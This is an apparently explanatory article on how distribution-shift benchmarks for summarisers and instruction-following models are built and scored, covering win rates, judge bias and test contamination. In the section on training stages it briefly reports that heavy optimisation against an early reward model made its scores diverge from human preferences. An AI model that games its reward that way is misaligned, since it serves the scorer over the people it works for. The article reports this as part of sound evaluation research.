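# Distribution shift benchmarks for summarisation and instruction-following models: how they are built and how shift size is measured

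## What a shifted test set is and why fine-tuned models need one

A distribution shift benchmark tests a machine learning model on examples that deliberately differ from its training data. For a language model that summarises documents or carries out typed requests, the aim is to find out how much of what it learned carries over to documents or requests unlike those it was trained on.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The posters had written their own summaries, and the team kept only posts whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). One summary opens "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." The team then tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. This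 measured how well the models summarised a different kind of text, which adding more Reddit posts to the test set could not have done. Human raters scored the best Reddit-trained model almost as high as a model of similar size trained on news summaries, even though the Reddit model's summaries were about half as long.

### The training stages

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

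Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to reproduce example answers, token by token. For the Reddit summariser, the examples were the posters' own summaries.

A reward model is a second model that learns to score answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the model is trained so that its scores predict those choices. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

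In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its SFT starting point, because the reward model's scores are only reliable for text similar to its training data. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard against an early reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with what people preferred. Distribution shift can therefore degrade a model during training, before anyone tests it.

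Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model can train directly on preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen reference model. Preference tuning is the common name for both RLHF and direct methods like DPO.

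Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. The SFT model generates N answers, and the reward model selects which one to show. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) uses 16 answers in its experiments. The method takes N times as much compute to run, but it helps experimenters see whether a benefit comes from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning.

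Developers now often add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert lists it as the newest of the three main kinds of post-training, after SFT and preference tuning.

Shift for a fine-tuned model is usually defined relative to its fine-tuning data, meaning the prompts, answers and preference labels used in all the stages after pretraining. News articles counted as a shift for the Reddit summariser because they were absent from its fine-tuning data, but its pretraining text almost certainly contained plenty of them, which may be part of why it handled them adequately.

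### In-distribution, shifted, and the gap between them

A distribution describes how often a source of data produces each possible prompt and answer. Nobody can write down the distribution of Reddit posts, so researchers work with a sample and usually set part of it aside before training. Those examples form an in-distribution test set because they come from the same process as the fine-tuning data, though the model has not seen them.

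How strictly test examples are separated from the training data affects how hard the test is. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on requests that customers had typed, and called the result InstructGPT. They divided the requests by customer, so that no customer's requests appeared in both the training and test data. This makes the test harder than a random split would, because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other. It is still an in-distribution test, because all the customers were using the same service.

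A shifted test set consists of examples that differ from the fine-tuning data in a stated way, such as being news articles instead of forum posts. Many papers call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. Stating the difference is important, especially because there is no agreed way to measure how different two bodies of text are.

The two test sets need to be scored with the same metric. For generated text this is often a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer or to another model's. The generalisation gap is the score on the in-distribution test set minus the score on the shifted one. Kirk and colleagues define it this way, as do Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*.

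Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge compares a summariser's output with human-written summaries for 500 held-out Reddit posts and prefers the model's version 310 times, an in-distribution win rate of 62%. On 500 news articles, the judge prefers the model's version 235 times, or 47%. The generalisation gap is 62 − 47 = 15 percentage points. A second model that wins 40% on Reddit and 38% on news has a gap of only 2 points but is worse on both, so any report of the gap should include both win rates.

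### A change in the inputs and a change in the right answer

The joint distribution of prompts x and answers y factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each prompt occurs and p(y|x) describes what counts as a good answer for a given prompt. A test set can differ from the fine-tuning data in either factor or both.

If a summarisation model is fine-tuned on Reddit posts about relationships and tested on Reddit posts about car repair, with the same conventions for a good summary, only the input distribution p(x) has changed. p(y|x) changes when the same articles are summarised for an editor with different requirements. One editor may want a single plain sentence, while another wants three bullet points with every name and figure, so a summary that suits the first fails with the second.

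Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and few of the requests in it were about programming code, so Ouyang and colleagues were shifting the inputs when they tried this instruction-following model on code and other languages. The model could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, but they tested this informally and did not score the results.

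The same team also tested a change in what counts as the right answer. It split its labellers (the contractors who compared answers) into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on labellers the reward models had learned from to 69.6% on those they had not. The drop was small, but so was the shift, since all five groups had passed the same screening test. The main experiment contains a sharper change that is easy to miss. The requests came from the same source throughout, but labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training and were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

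Moving from Reddit to news changes both the subject matter and the kind of summary the reference writers produced. If a model's win rate falls on news, we cannot tell from that alone whether the model misread the articles or summarised them well but in the wrong style.

The terms for these shifts are inconsistent. A change in p(x) alone is usually called covariate shift. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, call a change in p(y|x) alone "label shift" and note that others call it "concept shift". But *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" for a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each label. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) warns that some authors use "concept shift" for any distribution shift. It is therefore safer to state which factor changes.

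The two also need different treatment. As an example of a change in the right answer, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. A translation system that has learned one region's word will be wrong in another, however capable it is, because it cannot tell which region it is in. Hupkes and colleagues argue that if the same input has contradictory right answers in training and testing, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. They suggest adding the missing information to the input. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review, and a tag naming the product shows which is meant. For the two editors above, the equivalent is to write the house style into the prompt. The test then measures whether the model can follow an unfamiliar style guide, which is fairer than making it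 guess the style.

More fine-tuning data won't necessarily help a model when the standard has changed, either. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* calculates how the error of a linear regression, a far simpler model than any language model, changes as its training set grows. The error falls steadily without a shift, but it can rise if p(y|x) changes enough, because more data makes the model fit the old rule more closely.

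### Why generated text is harder to test

Summaries are harder to score than the output of a spam filter, which is either right or wrong, so that a short program can count the errors. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and most share few words with the reference summary, which makes automatic measures of word overlap unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues compared the most common measure, ROUGE, with human choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time when the summaries came from supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models, and about 50% of the time, which is chance level, when they came from the model trained with human feedback. Researchers therefore ask a judge which of two answers is better, and the score then depends on the judge and the reference answer as well as the model.

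Reference quality varies between datasets. The labellers in that study preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to its reference summary. A 50% win rate is easier to reach against references like these than against careful human summaries. If the shifted test set has weaker references than the in-distribution one, the measured generalisation gap will be too small.

Judges also disagree. The researchers on the Reddit project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Many recent studies use a model judge, a language model prompted to pick the better answer, but this does not remove the noise. Karouzos and colleagues compared their model judge with people on 60 question-answering items per domain. It agreed with them 62% to 80% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time. That is about as much agreement as one could expect from a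 model judge, though the sample is small.

Differences in summary length also make the models harder to compare. On Reddit, controlling for length lowered the win rate of the human-feedback models by about 5 points. On news, the summaries from the Reddit-trained and news-trained models hardly overlapped in length, so Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing summaries directly.

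### What an ordinary held-out test misses

People who use a deployed model ask for things its fine-tuning data did not contain. A test set drawn from that same data has no examples of these requests, so a high score on it does not show how well the model handles them. Hupkes and colleagues survey many language systems that scored very well on random splits and then failed on a different genre or topic, or on longer sentences. For preference-tuned models, the evidence came late. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues wrote that almost all earlier work on RLHF had tested models on the same distribution of inputs used to train them. Their own tests covered forum posts, news and multi-step instructions.

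How well a fine-tuned model handles shifted data may affect the choice of training method. Lambert says that RLHF generalises far better across domains than SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) attributes a similar contrast to SFT quickly building specialised internal features, while reinforcement learning preserves more of the pretrained model's representations. However, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes the effect of fine-tuning on out-of-distribution performance as little understood. It criticises an earlier comparison of fine-tuned models for not controlling for their in-distribution scores or for the size and quality of the pretrained models. To find out how well a particular model generalises, a developer has to test it on shifted data.

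The InstructGPT project shows what can go wrong without a shifted test set. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two large collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. They then compared each model with an SFT model trained on only about 13,000 prompts, using real customers' requests. Judges preferred the FLAN model's answers in 29.8% of comparisons, the T0 model's in 26.8%, and InstructGPT's in 73.4%. Some of the gap may reflect the judges' taste, since they came from the same team of labellers that had written the SFT model's example answers. But the customers' requests also differed from the tasks in the public datasets. Classification and question answering, which public datasets favour because they are easy to score, made up about 18% of the requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made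 up about 57%. Held-out examples from FLAN would have had the same skew as its training examples, and the FLAN model could have done very well on them.

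## Choosing what should differ between training and test data

Before collecting any text, anyone building a shifted test set needs to decide which training stage the test should differ from, what should differ, whether to change one thing or several, and whether to use an existing difference or create one. They then need to check that the model has not already seen the test.

### Which training stage

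Benchmark builders usually choose test data that differ from the SFT data. The developer has the SFT data, they are small enough to search, and most people want to know whether the model can do things its example answers didn't cover.

Test data that differs from the preference data is useful for checking whether preference tuning taught the model something general, such as putting the main point first, or only what people liked on one kind of prompt. A builder can also test the reward model alone by giving it pairs of answers from a new domain and counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. This is worth doing before running reinforcement learning on that domain.

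In small experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modelling and reinforcement learning often use data from the same source. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split each of their datasets into 20% for SFT, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning, so a test set that differs from the dataset differs from the training data for all three stages. A developer who mixes many sources has to check each stage's data separately, because prompts missing from the SFT data may appear in the preference data.

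The most ambitious option is to use test data that differs from the model's pretraining data. This would show whether the model can handle something entirely new to it, but most models' pretraining data is private, so nobody outside the company can confirm the difference.

### What should differ, and how many things at once

The model's intended use should mostly determine what differs between training and test data. If a summariser trained on forum posts will be used on court judgments, the two sets should differ in genre. They should differ in user population if the model's users will soon be nurses instead of programmers.

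Topic, genre and source are the easiest properties to vary because existing datasets already differ in them. Over 30% of the 619 generalisation experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed involved a change of domain, though they concede that "domain" has no precise definition. Length is easier to define, and a builder can vary it within a single dataset by putting all the long documents in the test set. For instruction-following models, the builder can withhold a kind of task, such as translation, or a constraint, such as a word limit, which has the advantage that a program can check whether the answer meets it. Testing on text from a different period suits models that will be used for years. A change of user population matters for fairness, which was the main motivation for only 3% of the experiments in that review.

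If only one of these properties changes, a drop in the score has one likely cause. But real deployments usually change several at once, as the move from Reddit posts to news does. Benchmark builders with enough resources should test both single and combined changes, using separate test sets of Reddit posts on new topics, unusually long Reddit posts, and news articles. If the model does well on the first two sets but poorly on news, neither topic nor length alone is likely to be the cause. Low scores do not establish a shift, because examples can be hard even when they come from the same distribution as the training data.

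### Natural and manufactured differences

Hupkes and colleagues describe the options using a property τ of each example and a rule f(τ) that assigns the example to the training or test data. If τ is length, the rule might assign every document over 1,000 words to the test set. A builder who uses two existing datasets that already differ, such as Reddit posts and news articles, controls neither the examples nor the rule. A builder who splits one natural dataset controls the rule, and one who writes or generates the examples controls both.

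Natural differences between training and test data are better for predicting how a model will perform in use, while manufactured ones are better for finding which property causes trouble. Almost half of the experiments in the review used naturally different datasets, and 11% used only generated data. However, more than a fifth of the practically motivated studies used artificial splits or fully generated data, and the reviewers doubt how much these can show about a model's performance in practice. They knew of very few studies that compared results on generated and natural shifts, so a benchmark builder cannot assume that a model that fails on generated examples will also fail on natural ones.

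### Two tests in the GenBench taxonomy

The GenBench taxonomy, by Hupkes and colleagues, records these decisions on five axes. The table below applies it to the summarisation test by Stiennon and colleagues and an instruction test by Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues tuned models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, and tested them on MT-Bench, a widely used set of two-turn questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers.

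| Axis | Options | Reddit posts to news | UltraFeedback to MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use; comparison with human learning; whether the model has really learned the task; fairness | Practical use | Practical use |
| Type of generalisation | To new combinations of known parts, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains; robustness to quirks of the training data | Domains | Tasks, probably |
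| Type of shift | In the inputs; in the right answers; in both; several shifts at once; assumed | Both | Assumed |
| Source of shift | Natural; split of a natural dataset; one side generated; everything generated | Natural | Natural (two existing datasets) |
| Place in the pipeline | Training to test; fine-tuning to test; pretraining to fine-tuning; pretraining to test; several | Fine-tuning to test | Fine-tuning to test |

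The "both" in the Reddit column is debatable. Under the taxonomy, a change of domain counts as a change in the inputs as long as the task stays the same. But the news summaries follow different conventions from the Reddit ones, so "both" seems more accurate. The taxonomy also has only one slot for fine-tuning, so a builder should state whether the test data differs from the SFT data, the preference data or both.

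### What the model may have seen in pretraining

A model may have seen a public dataset during pretraining even if the dataset is absent from its fine-tuning data, so "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous unless a paper specifies the training stage. It is still reasonable to compare two fine-tuning methods on news if they start from the same pretrained model, because both versions have had the same exposure to news. But that exposure makes news an invalid test of whether a model can summarise unfamiliar text.

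It also matters whether the model saw similar articles, the test articles themselves, or the test articles with their reference summaries. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites work on code models in which one kind of exposure, "paired contamination", had a substantial effect when researchers used the pretrained model directly, but a limited one after fine-tuning. This is mildly reassuring for fine-tuned summarisers, but results on code may not apply to summarisation.

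The cheapest check is n-gram overlap, a search for runs of n words or tokens that the test and the training data share. Some versions count characters instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and calculated:

η = strings found in the corpus ÷ strings in the item

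They called an item clean if η was below 20% and dirty if it was 80% or more. In DCLM-baseline, a pretraining corpus with data up to 2022, they found that 40.1% of the items they sampled from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, were dirty. For reading tests they searched for the passages and not the questions. The equivalent for a summarisation test would be finding the articles in the training data, but not necessarily the summaries.

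This search finds only exact matches, so it misses paraphrases and translations, as *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. A small overlap also does not prove that a model was trained on a text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses texts selected for being absent from OLMo 2's published training data, yet they still shared an average of 5.3% of their 13-grams with it.

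A near-duplicate search can catch reworded test items. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the builder inspects the training texts whose vectors lie closest to each test item's. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, and used a model to judge which close pairs posed the same problem. Every exercise in MBPP, a Python programming test, had at least one equivalent in the training data. None of the standard decontamination filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs they had found. They also found that the reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles word for word, which Olmo's developers have since fixed.

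Near-duplicate searches take a lot of compute and still miss some duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues had enough compute to search only 1% of the pretraining data. Even among the closest pairs, with a similarity above 0.8, only 60–85% were duplicates, so a person or a model has to check them. The model they used as a judge missed 30.4% of one kind of duplicate.

Deleting duplicated items does not fully fix a test. The same team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as high as on the half whose rewrites it had trained on. Its score on a related test did not improve, but that score was close to chance. In news summarisation, the nearest equivalent might be two outlets reporting the same event, though it is unclear whether the effect would be as large.

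Choosing texts dated after the training cut-off avoids most of this searching for test texts in the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) rates a later date as "evidence, not proof" that the model has not seen a text. New articles reuse old ones, and a stated cut-off may cover pretraining but not later fine-tuning. Newer articles also come from a different period than the training data, so a test meant to vary only the genre also varies the period. Adding Reddit posts from the same months to the in-distribution test set would correct for that.

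If a model's pretraining data are public, as they are for Olmo 3 and Pythia, the benchmark builder can search them for the test data. The result applies only to that model, because test data missing from Olmo 3's pretraining data may still appear in a commercial model's.

If a model's training data are secret but its token probabilities are available, researchers can use statistical detectors to try to infer what it was trained on. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of these detectors on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

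- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with texts the model has certainly not seen, and needs both to come from the same distribution. It wrongly flagged two benchmarks, possibly because their training and test splits differ slightly. A shifted test set differs from the in-distribution one on purpose, so the builder cannot use the in-distribution set for the comparison and needs spare unseen examples from the shifted source.
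- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison texts. With 2,000 texts per set, about the size of a benchmark, it was right in 12 of 32 cases, against 23 of 32 when its generator had far more text to learn from.
- CoDeC measures whether showing the model another example from the dataset lowers its confidence. It could rank broad sources by familiarity, but could barely separate the training and test splits of one benchmark.

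Pretraining exposure is also the hardest kind to detect. In *OLMo-Detect*, two simple detectors did worse on pretraining texts than on texts from later training stages. If any of these checks finds no exposure, exposure is less likely but still possible.

### Calling a benchmark out-of-distribution without checking

Fine-tuning datasets are usually small enough to search completely for overlap with the test data, but some researchers don't do this. Sun and colleagues call MT-Bench out-of-distribution for models tuned on UltraFeedback, but their main text reports no comparison between the two sets of prompts. They chose MT-Bench because UltraFeedback is "not tailored to a specific task", which if anything makes overlap more likely.

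Their training method, which rewards a model for exploring less predictable wording, beat ordinary RLHF on MT-Bench with all four models they tried, scoring 5.68 against 5.35 for Gemma-2B. That comparison is fair because both versions were trained on the same data. Their claim of "strong generalization capability" has less support. They judged the quality of UltraFeedback answers with a reward model and of MT-Bench answers with GPT-4, so a generalisation gap can't be calculated from the results.

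Hupkes and colleagues call this an assumed shift. They found that it became more common in the years up to 2022, and suspected that the main reason was the growth of huge, often private training corpora. That reason would justify not checking Gemma's pretraining data, but UltraFeedback is public and its 61,000 pairs are easy to search.

### Why a shifted test wears out

As people use a test set, its examples leak into training data. Papers and blogs quote them, quiz sites copy them, and later web crawls collect those pages. Xu and colleagues found that 0.2% of sampled items from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were contaminated in the training corpus DCLM-baseline, compared with 5.5% in a web crawl from January 2025. The figure was only 0.8% in the next crawl they checked, so a single crawl is not a reliable measure of how much a test set has leaked.

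Developers also add popular benchmarks to their post-training data. Zarzecki and colleagues note that this makes contamination more likely and harder to detect. Once a developer adds a news dataset to the fine-tuning mixture, news is no longer a distribution shift for that model, even if none of the test articles were in the training data.

Choosing the model with the best test score tends to inflate that score, even when no test data has leaked into training. If 20 equally good versions of a summariser each have a true win rate of 50% on news and are tested on 500 articles, the standard error of each measured win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will on average score about 1.9 standard errors too high, at 54%. Reporting that version's score makes the generalisation gap look 4 points smaller than it is.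 In practice the versions are tested on the same articles, so their errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller.

Something similar may have happened with older language benchmarks. Hupkes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gorman and Bedrick in which models scored much lower on new random splits than in published results on the standard splits. Keeping part of the test set private and refreshing it with new articles both help the test set stay useful for longer.

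### Checklist

- Name the training stage that the test differs from, and any stage nobody has checked.
- State the property that differs, and list what else changes with it.
- Use natural differences to predict performance in service, and manufactured ones to isolate a cause.
- Search all the fine-tuning data for exact matches and near-duplicates.
- Search the pretraining data if they are public. If they are not, report exposure as unknown.
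- Collect spare examples from the shifted source and keep them unpublished.
- Log every use of the test set to choose between models, and save an unused part for the final comparison.

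## One study's test sets, from forum posts to news and from single to multi-step instructions

Kirk and colleagues presented their study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. It is a good worked example because they built shifted test sets for both summarisation and instruction following, and compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RLHF and best-of-16 sampling on both tasks. The models are long out of date, but anyone building such a test now faces much the same choices and problems.

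### Where the Reddit and news pair came from

The summarisation half reuses two datasets from Stiennon and colleagues, who had not set out to build a benchmark. They trained on Reddit posts because the usual dataset, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, was too easy. Copying the first three sentences of an article does well on that dataset, while simple copying does poorly on Reddit posts. Since they hadn't trained on the news articles, they could use them to test transfer.

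The team started from about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They removed duplicates, posts of more than 512 tokens, and posts from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that a general reader would struggle to follow. After these cuts and the limit on summary length, 123,169 posts remained. About two thirds of them concern relationships, which the team admitted is a fairly specific domain.

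For the news test, the team gave the Reddit-trained models an article followed by "TL;DR:", the cue that ends every training prompt. The training prompts also contained a subreddit name and a title, which the news prompts lacked. The team cut the articles to 512 tokens for these models, while the comparison model they had fine-tuned on news could read up to 1,999. Cutting the articles probably did little harm, since news articles tend to put the main points first, but it is another difference between the two tests.

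Stiennon and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback wrote better summaries of news than supervised models did, and concluded from this that they generalise much better to new domains. But the human-feedback models had also written better summaries of Reddit posts, so the result does not establish that their quality fell less between Reddit and news.

### The summarisation experiment

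Kirk and colleagues calculated a generalisation gap for each method. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 of the Reddit posts, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons by Stiennon's labellers. They used the held-out Reddit posts as the in-distribution test set and the CNN/Daily Mail test set as the shifted one. GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the human-written reference.

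The researchers tried three to five learning rates for each model and chose between them using only Reddit data, reasoning that a developer usually has no data from the setting where the model will be used. Leaving the news data out of tuning also kept it valid as a test of distribution shift.

Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both test sets, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. So the RLHF model summarised news better than the SFT model only because it was already better on forum posts.

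The reward model agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. People also agree with each other less often on the news comparisons, which lowers the best accuracy to expect there, so the reward model may not have got worse at all. Best-of-16 relies on both the SFT model and the reward model, so if both had got worse on news, its gap should have been wider than that of SFT alone. The gaps were the same, so Kirk and colleagues infer that the whole drop came from the SFT model. The inference is reasonable, though they measured the reward model's accuracy on summaries by other models, taken from the earlier study's comparisons.

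RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Win rates do not measure this, and a benchmark that scores one answer per prompt would not detect it. The team drew 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs, and the RLHF model's were far more alike than the SFT model's in both wording and content. In a parallel experiment with another model family, a score for varied wording averaged 0.79 for the largest SFT model and 0.07 for the largest RLHF model. Strengthening the penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its SFT starting point did not restore the variety and generally lowered the win rates.

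### Checking the judge

All these gaps depend on GPT-4's judgement, which Kirk and colleagues checked in two ways. They first ran GPT-4 on comparisons that Stiennon's labellers had already judged. It chose the same summary as the labeller 71.7% of the time on Reddit and 65.5% on news. The labellers agreed with each other about 70% of the time on Reddit and 66% on news, so by this measure GPT-4 was about as reliable as a person on both datasets.

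Then they took 25 inputs from each test set and had two people judge the new models' summaries against the references.

| | Reddit, SFT | Reddit, RLHF | News, SFT | News, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate according to GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Win rate according to people | 40% | 48% | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 and people | 72% | 69% | 72% | 74% |

Kirk and colleagues describe this as good agreement, and for most of the table it is, but GPT-4 and the human raters disagree about which model has the smaller generalisation gap. By GPT-4's ratings, the SFT model's gap is 40 − 8 = 32 points and the RLHF model's is 40 − 24 = 16, half as large. By the human ratings, the SFT model's gap is smaller, at 10 points compared with 18 for the RLHF model.

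The sample is much too small to show which is right. A win rate of 8% on 25 articles is two wins. The gap between two such win rates has a standard error of about 13 points, or somewhat less because two people judged each summary, so the human figures of 10 and 18 are statistically indistinguishable. The sample may also be unusual, because GPT-4 gave SFT and RLHF similar gaps in the main experiment.

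The disagreement over the SFT model's news summaries is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4 and the people were judging the same 25 summaries. They disagreed in 28% of cases, and the model's win rate was 22 points lower when GPT-4 judged. So in about 25% of all cases, a person must have chosen the model's summary and GPT-4 the reference. On Reddit they disagreed about the SFT model just as often, but the disagreements cancelled out and both gave it a 40% win rate.

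Random mistakes could not easily produce this pattern. If people prefer the model's summary 30% of the time and a judge reverses 28% of their choices at random, the win rate based on the judge's choices will be 0.30 × 0.72 + 0.70 × 0.28, or about 41%. Random mistakes pull a low win rate up towards 50%, but the win rate based on GPT-4's choices was far below 30%.

If GPT-4 underrated the SFT model this much across the whole news test set, the measured gap for SFT is too large, and an unbiased judge might have found that SFT lost less than RLHF. A sample of 25 articles is too small to tell. Benchmark builders can check for this by comparing the judge's win rate with the human win rate for each model on each test set, because an overall agreement rate does not reveal a bias that affects only one model or test set. This would take a few hundred articles, since the standard error of a 30% win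 rate is about 2 points with 400 articles.

### Three narrower splits of the Reddit data

Kirk and colleagues also tested smaller shifts within the Reddit data, each based on a single property. These tests used OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

| Split | Training posts | Shifted test posts | Number for training | In-distribution test | Shifted test |
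|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Under 245 words, the median | The longer posts | 58,770 | 3,303 | 3,250 |
| Sentiment | Below the median on an automatic sentiment score | The more positive posts | 58,361 | 3,276 | 3,277 |
| Subreddit | r/relationships only | All other subreddits | 63,324 | 3,539 | 3,014 |

They split the preference data in the same way as the posts and summaries. Otherwise, the RLHF model could have learned about long posts through the reward model.

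For the SFT models, the sentiment and subreddit splits produced almost no gap, but long posts were harder. Averaged over the three splits, best-of-N sampling generalised best and SFT worst, and the gap was smaller for larger RLHF models.

One likely reason for the small gaps is that the shifts were small. The subreddit split is supposed to move the model away from relationship problems, but the "other" subreddits include r/relationship_advice, r/dating_advice and r/BreakUps. By Stiennon and colleagues' published counts, those three supply about 23% of the training posts outside r/relationships, and presumably a similar share of the test posts. Splitting by topic, with all four forums on the training side, would give a cleaner test. The length split is narrow too. Earlier filtering had removed every post over 512 tokens, so a "long" post has at most about 400 words.

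The scoring also differs from that of the news experiment. The team replaced GPT-4 with a reward model trained on all the preference data, from both sides of every split. Its scores are not win rates, so they can't be compared with the news gap. Its training data included the comparisons used to train the reward models for RLHF and best-of-N, so the scoring model might share some of their mistakes, which would favour those two methods over SFT.

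### The instruction-following test sets

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used models that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had released with *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for running preference-tuning experiments cheaply, rather than training their own. These models were also based on LLaMA 7B.

The prompts used to train those models came from Self-Instruct, a procedure in which a language model writes the instructions. A researcher writes a small set of seed instructions, gives the model some of them with a list of requirements, and asks for similar ones. A model also writes the answers, in this case OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The method produces thousands of prompts for very little money, but they tend to reflect the seeds and the habits of the model that wrote them.

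Dubois and colleagues had a pool of 52,000 examples made this way. They used 10,000 for SFT, 10,000 for preference comparisons, 20,000 for methods such as reinforcement learning and 2,000 for tuning, and kept 10,000 in reserve. None of these examples made a safe in-distribution test set, because Dubois and colleagues had trained one of their baseline models on all 52,000, and the 2,000 had also influenced which models they chose. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran the procedure again to produce new prompts that had played no part in training or choosing models.

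Regenerating a test set like this takes little effort and uses the same process that produced the training data. But a model that works from similar seeds may well write near-duplicates of its earlier prompts, and the team does not report searching for any.

**AlpacaEval.** The first shifted test set contains 805 instructions that Dubois and colleagues collected from five public sources: 252 from the Self-Instruct project's own test set, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They include a request for toys that encourage imaginative play and a question about the causes of the Great Depression. Dubois and colleagues could not release real requests to a public demo of a model called Alpaca for privacy reasons, so they used this collection as a substitute. To check it, they tested 11 systems on both the collection and 200 of the real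 requests, and the two sets of win rates were strongly correlated (r² = 0.97).

This makes AlpacaEval a reasonable guide to simple, one-off requests to a chatbot. It is less clear how much its prompts differ from the training prompts, because nearly a third of them come from the project that invented the procedure used to create the training data, and Kirk and colleagues did not measure the difference.

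**Sequential Instructions.** They built the second shifted test set themselves, changing the seed instructions and the Self-Instruct prompt to produce requests with several steps. They prompted text-davinci-003 for 20 instructions at a time, with eight requirements. Most are general: the instructions should be in English, use varied verbs, mix questions with commands, cover several types of task and request only what a text model can do, and the answers should be under 100 words. The shift comes from the requirement that each instruction contain multiple steps, each related to the ones before.

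In one of the resulting prompts, the model must list items in a first aid kit and explain why each is important. In another, it must summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

The team describes no step for filtering out prompts that broke the rules, and the examples vary in how much the order of their steps matters. A model cannot explain why the items in its first aid kit are important until it has listed some. But it could answer the three parts of the Cold War prompt in almost any order, so that prompt mostly tests whether the model answers every part. Anyone reusing the method should have people check a sample of the prompts, and decide beforehand whether the test is for following steps in order or for answering every part.

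### What happened on the instructions

On AlpacaEval, the three methods had similar gaps, as they did on news. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT. RLHF also beat best-of-16 on all three instruction test sets, whereas best-of-16 had beaten RLHF on summarisation. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the results differed.

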